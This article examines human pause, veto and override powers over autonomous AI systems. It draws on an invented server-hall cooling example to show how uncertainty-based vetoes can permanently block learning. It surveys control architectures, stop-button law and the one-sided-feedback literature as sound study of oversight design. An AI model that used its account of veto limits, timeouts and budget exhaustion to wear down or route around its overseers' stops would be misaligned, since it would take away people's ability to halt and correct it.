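# Human pause and veto power over autonomous AI decisions, and when vetoes stop a system from learning

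## The problem: supervisors who veto what is uncertain, and systems that learn by acting

Autonomous AI systems choose and carry out actions without waiting for a person to decide. The people responsible for such a system can usually pause it, veto a particular decision, or substitute their own. These powers exist to prevent harm, but they also affect what the system can learn, because a system that improves with experience gets much of that experience from its own actions and gets none from the actions people veto.

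The loss is often small, but it becomes serious when the supervisor refuses an action because nobody knows how it will turn out and the only way to find out is to try it. Refusing leaves the outcome unknown, so the supervisor has the same reason to refuse next time, and this can continue indefinitely. Parts of this problem appear in reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn from the consequences of their actions), statistics, control theory, and distributed computing (the study of programs that run side by side and compete for the same resources).

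### Pause, veto and override

A pause temporarily stops a system or a class of its actions. A veto blocks a single proposed action. An override replaces the system's decision with a human's.

The EU's AI Act contains versions of all three. *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Disregarding an output is in effect a veto, and using the stop button is a pause if the system may start again. Reversal is a borderline case because the action has already run and some of its consequences are on record.

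Other writers use these terms differently. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a theoretical paper on human intervention and the goals of AI agents, uses "veto" for a standing power to modify, cap, suspend or terminate an agent or its goal, which is far broader than refusing one action. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes a "commitment pause", in which an agent about to make a binding commitment stops, states the consequences and asks for explicit approval. In the narrower vocabulary, the wait is a pause and a refusal at the end of it is a veto.

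The distinction matters because the three powers affect the data differently. In a log where each line records what the system did and what followed, a pause leaves a gap. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI controller that ran the cooling plants of two large facilities. The paper's graph of cumulative energy savings is flat for a stretch in August, when the researchers paused the experiment, and the savings resumed afterwards. A pause removes useful and useless hours alike, and the main loss is time.

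A veto blocks only one kind of action, so the system's log keeps growing but never records any actions of that kind. After a year it may hold a hundred thousand entries, none of which bears on the action in dispute.

When a human overrides the system, the log records the human's choice and its results instead of the system's. Those records can teach little about the choice the system would have made. Luo and colleagues had most of a year of records from the plant's usual controller, which followed fixed rules and kept many of its actions the same throughout. Models trained on these records often predicted energy use from the sensor readings alone, without using the actions. They scored well because the actions hardly varied, but they were of little use for choosing between actions. The team came to favour training on data from the AI controller itself.

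In a plant that has to keep running, pausing an AI controller can amount to overriding it. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that DeepMind and Google built for Google's data centres. Its operators can leave AI control at any time, and the on-site rules then take over. The AI controller stops, but the servers still need cooling, so the log keeps recording actions, now set by the rules.

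### How a system learns by acting

In reinforcement learning, the *state* is what the system can observe at a given moment, an *action* is what it does in response, and the *reward* is a number that scores the result. The system looks for a policy, a rule that assigns actions to states, with the highest total reward over time. In Luo and colleagues' work on cooling plants, the state was a set of 50 measurements, refreshed every five minutes. An action consisted of 12 values, including temperature settings and on/off switches, and the reward was the negative of the energy used in the next five minutes. A system that always takes the action that looks best so far may never find a better one, so it also needs *exploration*, which means taking some actions partly to learn from their results. This controller normally lowered the scores of actions whose effects it could not predict well, but with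 a preset probability it explored by raising their scores instead. It used 9% less energy than the rule-based controller at one site and 13% less at the other. Data were scarce, at about 300 records a day.

Bayes' rule determines how far a result should change a belief. Each possible explanation starts with a probability. When a result comes in, the rule multiplies each explanation's probability by the probability of that result if the explanation were true, then rescales so that the total is one again. With only two explanations, the rule is simplest in terms of odds. If a mechanic thinks two faults are equally likely, then hears a noise that one fault produces three times as often as the other, the odds move from 1:1 to 3:1, and the probability of the noisier fault rises from 50% to 75%. A result that is equally likely under both explanations leaves the odds unchanged, no matter how many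 such results come in.

### A server hall and a warmer setting

In an example with invented numbers, an AI controller runs the cooling of a hall full of servers and proposes a warmer setting to save money. Data centres can save 4% to 5% in energy costs for every 1°F they raise the temperature of the air entering the servers, according to ENERGY STAR's *Raise the Temperature*, a page of advice from the US government's energy-efficiency programme.

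The controller would test the warmer setting in one-hour trials. The setting causes temperature alarms in either 2% or 10% of trials, and the result of one trial does not affect the next. Nobody knows which rate is correct, and both are thought equally likely. The setting is worth having only if the rate is 2%. The supervisor vetoes a trial whenever the chance that the rate is 10% exceeds 5%.

At first that chance is 50%, ten times the supervisor's limit, so the supervisor vetoes the trial. The hall stays at its old setting for the hour, and the controller learns nothing about alarms at the new one. When it proposes the trial again, the chance is still 50%, and the supervisor vetoes it again. This continues even if the true rate is 2%. Thirty-five consecutive trials without an alarm would bring the chance of the bad case below 5% and end the vetoes, but the supervisor never allows the first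 trial.

The probabilities are correct given the available evidence, the supervisor applies a stated limit consistently, and the proposed test would answer the question. Yet together these lead the supervisor to permanently refuse a setting that is as likely as not to be good.

### Why the veto is reasonable

The 5% limit makes sense if the supervisor treats a bad hour as losing 19 times what a good hour gains. Suppose an hour at the warmer setting gains an amount G if the setting is good and loses an amount L if it is bad. The average result is a gain only if the chance of the bad case is below G/(G + L), which equals 5% when L is 19 times G.

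The ratio is not outlandish for a server hall. ENERGY STAR itself warns that higher temperatures can create hot spots, which can lead to equipment failure. The Uptime Institute's *Why regulation on temperature can be counterproductive* (2024) adds that warmer supply air leaves less time to act if the cooling system fails, and that in many data centres it saves no energy or even increases consumption. In an extreme case in November 2025, a cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago stopped trading on the markets of CME Group, one of the largest derivatives exchanges, for more than ten hours. Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) reports that the failure happened because staff and contractors had not followed the procedure for draining cooling towers before freezing weather. Since a warm setting did not cause the failure, the case shows how much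 disruption an overheated hall can cause, but not how often an alarm would lead to it. Most alarms presumably end with somebody turning the cooling up. The supervisor may not know the true ratio any better than the alarm rate.

The calculation compares one hour's gain with one hour's loss and leaves out what the system would learn in that hour, although that knowledge could be worth money for years. Unfortunately, the knowledge is most valuable when the danger is greatest. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023), which includes data-centre cooling among its applications, notes that the safety risk is especially high early in exploration.

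Theory also supports caution, at least where a mistake can be irreparable. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing observable beforehand distinguishes them, so no learning method can guarantee a good result. They note that nearly all of learning theory avoids this difficulty by assuming that a system can recover from any error. They propose a mentor whom the system can ask what to do in an unfamiliar situation.

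Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, a system that can ask a mentor for help either keeps asking constantly or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe. But they also proved that if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, and advice for one situation carries over to similar ones, the system can become about as safe as the mentor while the rate of its questions falls towards zero.

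Neither result solves the server hall problem, because both papers measure success against the mentor's performance. A controller that keeps the old setting forever, as its supervisor would, gets a perfect score. Asking for help passes on only what the mentor knows, and the mentor doesn't know the alarm rate either. The 2025 paper mentions earlier work by Kosoy in which a system does come to outperform its mentor, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and has a nonzero chance of taking the best one. If the warmer setting is the best one, a supervisor who always vetoes it doesn't meet the second condition.

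Replacing the supervisor with software would not help if the software also vetoes what is uncertain. Engineers have deliberately built such vetoes into two systems. The Google system described by Gamble and Gao estimates its confidence in every potential action and eliminates those with low confidence. The controller of Luo and colleagues predicts the sensor readings that each action would lead to, adds a margin for its own uncertainty, and discards the action if the total exceeds a limit. It explores only among the remaining actions.

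### Safety, liveness and starvation

Each veto is reasonable on its own, so the problem must lie in their combined effect. Distributed computing has precise terms for this. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides the properties one might want to prove about a program into two types. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. At a road junction, a safety property is that crossing streams of traffic never have a green light at the same time, and a liveness property is that every waiting car eventually gets a green light.

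Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, defined the distinction between safety and liveness precisely. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such runs. If a run breaks a safety property, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite stretch of a run, given the right continuation. They also proved that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property, so a full specification generally needs both.

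A process starves when it is permanently denied something it needs. A car on a side road starves if the lights always favor the main road when traffic is coming and the traffic never stops. No collision occurs and the lights work as designed, but the car never moves. In the server hall, the vetoes starve the controller's learning process of observations. They preserve a safety property, that the warmer setting never causes an alarm, and would do so even if they never stopped. Lamport made the corresponding point that runs in which the computer always picks the same process don't affect a program's safety, but a proof of liveness has to rule them out.

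For a system that learns under a veto, this leads to three guarantees that are easy to confuse.

*Learning is possible* if the rules allow at least one course of events that contains the trials needed. It is possible when the supervisor has discretion over vetoes, because the supervisor might allow those trials. It is not possible under the strict 5% rule if the system has no other source of evidence.

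The property *learning happens eventually* holds if every course of events that the rules allow contains those trials. This is a liveness property, which means that a system satisfies it only if the good thing, here learning, occurs in every one of its runs. Discretion alone does not guarantee that, because it allows supervisors to refuse forever. Alpern and Schneider's statement that the good thing always remains possible describes which properties count as liveness properties, and a system can meet that description without satisfying the property itself.

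*Learning happens by a known date* if every permitted course of events contains the trials before a fixed time. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that a requirement with a deadline has many characteristics of a safety property, although the same requirement without one is a classic case of liveness. Once the deadline has passed, anyone can check the log to see whether the requirement was met. If the trials only have to happen eventually, a supervisor who has vetoed every one for ten years has not yet violated the requirement.

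In all three cases, the rule guarantees only that the trials take place. Because alarms occur at random, a rule can set a deadline for the thirty-fifth trial but cannot ensure that the supervisor is convinced by then. If the true rate is 10%, the trials will probably show that the veto was right.

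## How a pause or veto rule is designed

Whether the controller in the server hall gets its thirty-five trials depends on the supervisor's veto rule. A rule that says only "The supervisor may veto any trial" doesn't specify whether a veto covers one trial or all of them, how long it lasts, or what happens if the supervisor is on holiday and nobody answers. Some ways of filling those gaps let a stop last forever, even though nobody intended it.

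### Who may stop what, and what starts it again

Anyone may press the red stop button on an escalator. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of stopping powers from railways to AI agents, notes that the danger in that case is obvious and pressing the button is generally safe. With an AI agent, the danger may be less obvious and stopping may be unsafe, so rules give the power to particular people. The EU's AI Act gives it to overseers assigned by the organisation using the system. A Korean statute lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. Perez doubts that a power spread so widely, with no dedicated institution behind it, would work in an emergency.

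A designer also has to decide how many people must agree. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes that an AI agent that has halted and cannot recover by itself should continue only after a registered person signs a decision. For important decisions, a set number of registered people must sign. Requiring several signatures protects against a stolen key or one reckless manager. But if one person can stop a system and three must agree to restart it, the system will tend to stay stopped.

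A rule also has to define how much a stop covers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026 and discussed by Perez, would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, end access to it, suspend one identified pattern of use, or shut a whole system down. In the server hall, the supervisor could refuse one hour at the warmer setting, refuse every setting above some temperature, or switch the controller off. A limit of ten vetoes a month is strict if each veto blocks one trial, but useless if a single veto can block every warm setting until further notice.

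A pause or veto rule needs to define what counts as one action. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a checkpoint that converts each proposal into a standard form before evaluating it, so that rewording a proposal doesn't make it a new action, but changing its substance does. Under that definition, raising a proposed temperature setting by a tenth of a degree creates a new action, and the count toward a limit on vetoes per action would restart at zero. Pausing one action can also delay others. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), an open specification for software that checks an agent's actions before they run, requires that when an action is waiting for more information, every action that needs its output must wait too. Under the specification, independent actions should continue.

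The condition for restarting can be a date, a person's decision or a piece of evidence. In June 2026 a US export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all users. Perez recounts that access returned in stages, ending on July 1, after the company had trained a classifier to block the demonstrated method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic could build that classifier while the public had no access. In the server hall, however, if trials are the only source of evidence, nobody can meet the condition "The trials may start once we know the alarm rate" while the trials are stopped. A restart condition should be one that can be met while the system is stopped.

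That depends partly on what the system may still do in the meantime. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which an agent can work on other tasks while a call awaits approval, so one risky operation cannot freeze the whole session. Fatmi's checkpoint keeps records that let operators test a new policy on past proposals without executing anything. This shows what the policy would have decided, but not what the action would have done. The controller in the server hall could also keep reading its sensors and running simulations. Whether either is relevant to the alarm rate depends on the hall and the simulator.

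### Ways to limit use

Rules can limit how often people use these powers in several ways, which differ most in what they allow in the worst case. Suppose the controller proposes one trial an hour, 24 hours a day, and the supervisor wants to refuse as many as the rule permits.

A fixed quota allows a set number of vetoes per period, say ten per calendar week. It is easy to explain and audit. But the count resets at midnight on Sunday, so the supervisor can refuse twenty trials in a row, the last ten of one week and the first ten of the next. Applying the limit to any seven-day period prevents this.

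A minimum gap is the shortest time allowed between the start of one stop and the start of the next. With a gap of twelve hours, the supervisor can refuse at most one in any twelve consecutive hourly trials. A gap alone may have no effect on pauses, because if a pause can also last twelve hours, the next one can begin as soon as it ends.

A cooldown avoids this because it starts when a stop ends. If a pause can last at most D hours and a cooldown of C hours follows it, the system is stopped for at most D/(D + C) of the time over many cycles. With six-hour pauses and eighteen-hour cooldowns, that is a quarter of the time. However, the supervisor cannot pause the system during those eighteen hours, whatever happens.

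A veto budget is a stock of vetoes that refills over time. If it holds at most B vetoes and gains r new ones per hour, the supervisor can use at most B + rT in any period of T hours, which is a full stock plus everything added during the period. With a stock of ten and one new veto every twelve hours, the maximum is 10 + 14 = 24 in a week. The supervisor can refuse ten trials in a row when something looks wrong, and after that about one every twelve hours. Network engineers use the same method, called a token bucket, to limit traffic. Because B limits the largest burst and r limits the long-run rate, a designer can allow many vetoes in response to a sudden scare without letting the supervisor keep vetoing at that rate indefinitely.

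A rule can also deduct more units from a limited stock for each consecutive veto of an action. If the first veto uses one unit, the second two, the third four and the fourth eight, a stock of ten units allows three consecutive vetoes. These use seven units, and the remaining three don't cover a fourth. Isolated vetoes still use few units, provided the deduction falls back once a trial has taken place.

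A rising burden of proof requires the supervisor to have stronger grounds each time they renew a veto, instead of limiting their stock of vetoes. Suppose the supervisor's 5% threshold in the server hall doubles with each renewal, to 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The chance of the bad alarm rate stays at 50%, because no trial takes place. That is enough to justify the first four vetoes but not the fifth, so the trial goes ahead.

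This ends the deadlock only because the standard eventually passes 50%. If the designer had capped it at 40%, the vetoes could have continued indefinitely. Nobody has learned anything that makes the trial safer. The designer has decided in advance that the risk is worth taking after four refusals, which may be sensible, but someone should make that decision knowingly. If the standard then drops back to 5%, the supervisor would have good grounds to start refusing again, because one trial without an alarm lowers the chance of the bad rate only from 50% to about 48%.

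These limits protect learning only if they count every action that can prevent a trial, whoever takes it. Five supervisors with ten vetoes each have fifty between them. A supervisor who has run out of vetoes can still block a trial if they can pause the controller or override it with the old setting.

### Why renewals have to count

A rule that limits the number and length of pauses can still allow a system to be stopped indefinitely if the pauses are renewable. Suppose a rule allows one pause a year, of at most twenty-four hours, renewable if the supervisor still has concerns. A supervisor who pauses the controller on January 1 and renews the pause every morning can keep it off all year without breaking the rule, and the log will show only one pause.

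If a rule allows n pauses of at most D hours each, and each pause can be renewed up to k times, the pauses can stop the system for at most n × D × (k + 1) hours in total. If there is no limit on renewals, there is no limit on the total either, even if the rule allows only one pause.

A designer can fix this by counting each renewal as a new pause with its own cooldown, or by capping the total time stopped in any period, however the supervisor divides it. The cap is harder to evade because it applies no matter what the stop is called. An open-ended hold needs the cap even more, since it continues without anyone having to renew it.

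An interruption can also be renewed by replacing it with a different kind. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, defines several kinds of interruption for AI agents. One of them, a deferral, has a deadline. When it passes, the governing software reassesses the action and may pause it or escalate it to someone with more authority. Each step is temporary, but the definitions don't limit the number of steps.

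Tallam requires every permission delegated to an agent to expire. If the agent needs a permission for longer, someone must renew it at intervals and record each renewal. A designer could apply the same rule to stops, so that each stop expires unless someone renews it and records the renewal.

### Halts, denials and silence

Fernandez explicitly distinguishes a halt, which leaves the matter undecided, from a denial, which settles it by permanently barring the action. The action doesn't run in either case, so an agent or an outside observer may see no difference, but the remedies differ. If trials are piling up because nobody has looked at them, the organisation needs more reviewers or a deadline. If a supervisor has refused them, more reviewers won't help, and someone has to examine the reasons.

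Tallam's scheme formally defines a denial as a pause of indefinite length. This describes the effect accurately, but if an organisation recorded a denial only as an indefinite pause, it couldn't distinguish a deliberate refusal from a forgotten request.

A pause rule needs a default for when no human responds in time, and most of the 2026 proposals deny the action. Errico's specification has two kinds of halt. One waits for a human's approval, and the specification recommends denial if the time runs out. The other is a deferral, used when information is missing, policies conflict or, in systems that score their own confidence, the score is too low. For deferrals, the specification requires denial as the default on timeout and forbids letting the action through. *Right to History* (2026), which describes a software kernel for controlling agents, also treats a timeout as a rejection.

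Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, attach a named approver, a deadline and a frozen copy of the request to each held call. An approval that arrives after the deadline does not override the expiry. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets the organisation choose whether a timeout ends the action or keeps it on hold. Under Tallam's pause, by contrast, the agent resumes when the timeout elapses, although later checks can still stop it.

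Refusal is a sensible default for the examples in *A Unified Policy Architecture*, which include permanently blocking a bank account and restarting a safety-critical industrial process. In the server hall, this default is a serious problem because an absent supervisor blocks the trials as completely as a hostile one. Errico's rules for deferral could reproduce the deadlock on their own. Low confidence triggers a deferral, and the action waits for more information. Only the trial would produce that information, so the wait times out and the action is denied.

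The opposite default lets the action go ahead unless someone objects in time. The system can then keep learning when the supervisor doesn't respond, but the hall is exposed to any harm the action causes while the supervisor is unavailable. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) suggests five criteria for deciding how much autonomy to give AI systems in software security: consequence, reversibility, time-criticality, verifiability and exposure to adversaries. These criteria also suit the choice of default. A one-hour trial that staff can watch on a temperature display and end by restoring the old setting could reasonably go ahead without a response, at least in a hall where there is enough time to react if the cooling falls behind, but permanently blocking someone's account should wait for approval.

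An approved action doesn't always run, either. The kernel in *Right to History* puts an approved action through all its checks again, because permissions may have changed during the wait. Fatmi's checkpoint also runs a new evaluation after recording the approval. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a call that was valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth. Millstone and colleagues release only the frozen copy of a request, so that the agent can't alter it after a person has reviewed it. Because approved actions may not run, anyone who wants to guarantee thirty-five trials should count the trials that ran, not the approvals.

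### What the proofs leave out

Several of these proposals come with proofs or formal guarantees, but these don't guarantee that a halted system will eventually act.

Fernandez proves that every halt ends either when the system recovers by itself or when a registered person signs a decision to resume, to deny or to recalibrate the system's baseline. The proof assumes that a person with a working key does sign, and it expressly excludes cases such as an unreachable signing device. A second theorem guarantees that the system assembles the evidence for that person within a time proportional to the size of its records, but it sets no limit on how long the person then takes.

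The accompanying simulation has the same gap. Over ten runs, the system halted 3,812 times, recovered by itself 2,012 times and obtained a signed decision the other 1,800 times. But a threshold rule in software made those decisions, so there was no human who could fail to answer. The simulation tested whether every halt leads to either recovery or a signed decision. It did not test how long the system might wait for a person to decide.

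Fatmi's checkpoint guarantees "liveness", meaning that every submitted action eventually receives one of three decisions: permit, defer or deny. Because deferral counts as a decision, the guarantee holds even if a deferred action waits forever. In one test, 500 requests were waiting on a single deferred action, and they received the answer a median of 2.1 milliseconds after the approval arrived. This measurement excluded the wait for approval.

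Another of Fatmi's guarantees is that the same action, under the same policies and recorded state, always gets the same decision. Neither a deferral nor a denial changes that state. This makes decisions easy to audit but can hinder learning, because a refused trial will be refused every time the controller proposes it until something else changes the state or the policies. The guarantees assume that every action passes through the checkpoint and that the tools obey it.

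Millstone and colleagues prove that the order in which policy rules match doesn't affect the result, and that an agent's own policy can never widen what the data's owner has allowed. They are the most explicit about the limits of their model, stating that its conditions for held calls are safety conditions and that it does not guarantee an answer from the approver. Their released prototype can hold a call but never carries it out afterward. Tallam offers structural arguments for the architecture's main properties, not formal proofs.

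These proposals mostly guarantee that a forbidden or undecided action won't run. A designer who also wants to guarantee that the trials take place has to do so separately, by limiting refusals and deciding how the system treats a lack of response.

### What law and company policy require

Legislators have concentrated on making sure that a stop exists. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to build in a stop button. Article 26(5) makes the organisation using the system responsible for suspending it. Perez notes that public authorities may not press the button themselves. They can instead restrict a system's sale or order its withdrawal.

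These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't limit how long a stop can last or how often an overseer can intervene, and it requires no waiting period between interventions. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, describes an overseer who can decide "if, when and how to intervene", which suggests that these choices belong to the overseer. An organisation could still limit vetoes of experimental settings internally, but a limit that left an overseer unable to halt a high-risk system would be hard to reconcile with Article 14.

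Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, international principles, technical standards and company frameworks. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping an AI system, and only three of those, from the EU, Korea and Vietnam, concern a system already running. None of the forty fully specifies when operation may resume.

In Perez's account, these laws restrict the reasons for stopping a system but not the number of stops. Vietnam's law ties suspension to a serious incident, and the Korean statute lets a company decline a shutdown request if it has good cause. Such conditions can prevent a frivolous stop, but they don't limit how long a justified stop lasts. China's 2024 safety requirements for generative AI do set a numerical threshold, but it applies to suspending users. A service must suspend a user who enters unlawful material three times in a row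 or five times in a day.

Microsoft took a similar direction in September 2026, when it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is due to guide development from 2027. These duties all apply to the model, and none limits how often or for how long a person may stop it.

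### Whether to limit the power at all

The lack of limits in law may be deliberate, because an unlimited power to stop a system is simple to use. The person using it doesn't have to check how many vetoes remain, decide whether a concern is worth one of them, or rely on a counter that may be faulty.

If pauses or vetoes are limited, the system's own behaviour can use them up just before someone needs one. A supervisor with ten vetoes who spends them on ten poor proposals can't block the eleventh. This can happen without any scheming by the system, since a broken sensor could have the same effect. One defence is to limit the proposals as well. Errico requires a cap on the number of deferred actions in a session, beyond which the software denies any more. The cap limits the reviewers' workload, but once it is reached, the software refuses good proposals as well as bad ones.

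An unlimited power to pause or veto can be weaker than it looks, because it works only when people use it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Perez describes video of riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without anyone pressing the stop button. An employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Reviewers of AI agents can also fail to intervene. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that too many approval requests lead to fatigue and blanket permissions. A tired reviewer with unlimited vetoes may rarely use them.

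Real incidents also suggest that people stop AI systems too rarely. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm, using two language models to classify them and resolving many of the difficult cases by hand. In 972 of them, about 80%, nobody stopped the system. In 340 of those cases, people had a way to stop it but didn't use it. In the other 632, stopping it was possible in principle, but the technology or legal authority to do so was missing.

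This is a good reason to be wary of anything that discourages stopping, but it is little evidence of how common excessive vetoes are, because the incidents come from a database of things that went wrong. A supervisor who refuses a harmless setting for a year wastes money and leaves a question unanswered, but the database is unlikely to include that refusal.

The two concerns may call for two separate powers. Ghanem argues that people should keep a last-resort authority to halt automated systems, since a fault may have compromised every check inside the system. A designer can leave that emergency stop unlimited and put a budget only on vetoes based on uncertainty. The two powers are hard to keep apart, because a supervisor who has used up the budget will be tempted to call the next doubt an emergency.

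In the server hall, a temperature reading could separate emergencies from doubts. If the air entering the servers is above a stated temperature, the supervisor may stop the trial as often as necessary, and each stop ends when the temperature returns to normal. If the supervisor refuses a setting only because it might cause alarms, the refusal counts against the veto budget. This works because a sensor detects overheating while there is still time to act. When a harm gives no warning, such as a payment to the wrong account, no measurement can separate an emergency from a doubt, and a limit on vetoes is much harder to justify.

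## Why a vetoed action leaves the uncertainty where it was

After a veto in the server hall, the controller still collects an hour of readings on the weather, server load and air temperature, but these provide no information about the alarm rate at the warmer setting. Feedback about that rate is one-sided, because it arrives only when the action goes ahead.

### Apple tasting

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) set out the standard model of one-sided feedback in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. In the usual model of learning from a stream of cases, a program accepts or rejects each case and then learns which response was right, but in apple tasting it learns this only for the cases it accepts. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces the name to a toy example in which a learner at a packaging plant looks at apples one at a time and decides from their appearance which to taste.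 The learner can find out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. A similar problem arises with spam filters when nobody reads the blocked mail.

The learner can make two kinds of mistake, tasting a bad apple and passing over a good one, but it only finds out about the first kind. Anyone who judges the learner by its visible mistakes will therefore conclude that it should taste fewer apples.

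A small example shows how missing feedback can increase mistakes. Suppose 10,000 apples arrive in 100 varieties, with 100 apples of each, and at most one variety is good. A learner that finds out the truth about every apple makes at most one mistake, because it can reject everything until it learns that it has rejected a good apple, then accept that variety from then on. With one-sided feedback, it can taste one apple of each variety, which may mean eating 100 bad ones, or skip the tasting and risk rejecting all 100 good apples. Mixing the two strategies still leaves a loss on the order of 100, the square root of the number of apples.

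*Apple Tasting* (2023) calls a problem learnable if the number of mistakes grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that mistakes become rarer over time. If one of the rules the learner is considering fits all the answers, the worst-case number of mistakes either stays constant, grows roughly as the square root of T, or grows in proportion to T. Some problems therefore remain learnable under one-sided feedback, though the learner makes more mistakes.

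The learner has to taste some apples that it expects to be bad. STAP, an algorithm from Helmbold, Littlestone and Long's *Apple Tasting* (2000), does this by randomly picking some of the apples it would have rejected. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) adapted STAP to decide when a learning program should check a readily available source of advice against an expert. The program kept a separate count of errors for each kind of advice, because some kinds were much more common than others and could have dominated a single count. Randomness is convenient but not essential when some rule fits all the answers. For that case, Chase and Mehalel proved in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) that a learner following a fixed procedure can succeed whenever a randomised one can.

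The learner does better still if it can choose what to taste next. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) studied this version in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, comparing it to a company that decides which applicants to interview. Suppose every temperature setting up to some unknown point is safe, every setting above it is unsafe, and one trial shows which kind a setting is. A learner that starts with the coolest setting and works upwards makes only one mistake, at the first unsafe setting, and then knows that all warmer settings are unsafe too. An adversary who chose the order and could space the settings as finely as it liked could force mistake after mistake.

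In all this work, the learner itself decides when to run a trial. The controller in the server hall can only propose one, and the supervisor decides whether it happens. Every mistake also has equal weight in the mathematics, whereas the supervisor considers the harm of a bad hour to be 19 times the benefit of a good one. The results show that one-sided feedback need not prevent learning, as long as someone is willing to accept cases that look bad.

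### How many trials the question needs

Evidence from repeated trials is easiest to add up in logarithms. Each result multiplies the odds by some number, which adds that number's logarithm to the log odds. With natural logarithms, the unit of evidence is the nat.

A trial without an alarm is 0.98/0.90 = 1.09 times as likely if the alarm rate is 2% as it is if the rate is 10%. It therefore adds 0.085 nats in favour of the lower rate. An alarm is five times as likely at the higher rate and subtracts 1.61 nats, which cancels about 19 trials without one. If the true rate is 2%, the average evidence from a trial is

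0.98 × 0.085 − 0.02 × 1.61 = 0.051 nats.

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two explanations, a standard measure of how well data distinguish them. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that each independent observation raises the log odds of the true theory over a rival by this amount on average.

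Moving from even odds to 20 to 1, slightly past the supervisor's 5% limit, takes ln 20, or about 3.0 nats of evidence. At an average of 0.051 nats per trial, this requires about 59 trials. The earlier figure of 35 trials is enough only if none of them causes an alarm, which has a 49% chance of happening at a 2% alarm rate. If the true rate is 10%, the average trial gives 0.084 nats in the other direction, so a bad setting can usually be identified in fewer trials.

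Under the supervisor's rule, none of the 59 trials takes place, so the chance of the bad rate stays at 50%.

If the supervisor lets one proposal in ten through at random, the average evidence falls to 0.0051 nats per proposal, and the controller needs about 590 proposals. At one an hour, that takes 25 days, which is ten times as long as with no vetoes but still finite. Learning still requires causing alarms, about one in the 59 trials if the setting is good and about six if it is bad.

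### The condition for starvation

The same calculation works for any veto rule. Let p be the chance that a proposal goes ahead, given what everyone currently believes. Let D be the average evidence from a trial, and E the average evidence from whatever the system observes when the supervisor refuses. The average evidence per proposal is then

p × D + (1 − p) × E.

In the server hall, p is zero because the chance that the bad alarm rate is the true one is above 5%, and E is zero because the readings at the old setting look the same whichever alarm rate is true. The belief therefore doesn't change, and p stays at zero because it depends only on the belief.

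In general, learning stops at the current belief when the supervisor vetoes every action whose results would help tell the explanations apart, and everything else the system can observe is equally likely under every explanation. If the supervisor's rule depends only on the belief, learning stops permanently. A veto budget can let learning resume because p rises when the vetoes run out, even though nobody has learned anything. Evidence from another source makes E greater than zero. The veto itself may be such a source if the supervisor knows something that the controller does not, which is not the case in this example.

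The condition also explains why a well-known result about Bayesian learning does not apply here. Bengio and colleagues prove a version in which the probability of the true theory tends to one as independent observations accumulate, as long as it did not start at zero. The proof requires every theory to predict a different distribution of data. Under a permanent veto, the two alarm rates predict exactly the same log, so more entries cannot show which rate is correct.

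### Learning that stops too soon

A supervisor who starts out willing to allow trials can end up in the same position. Suppose the supervisor initially puts the chance of the bad rate at 4%, just below the limit, and allows the trials to begin. If the first trial causes an alarm, that chance rises to 17% and the supervisor vetoes the next. Even a good setting causes an alarm in 2% of trials, and any alarm in the first 17 trials is enough to trigger the veto. The chance of at least one alarm in those 17 trials is 29%, so at least 29% of good settings would be permanently vetoed because of bad luck.

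The supervisor's arithmetic is correct in these cases too. If 4% is the right starting figure, then among halls where the first trial causes an alarm, 17% have a bad setting and 83% have a good one. The rule prevents anyone from finding out which halls have the good setting.

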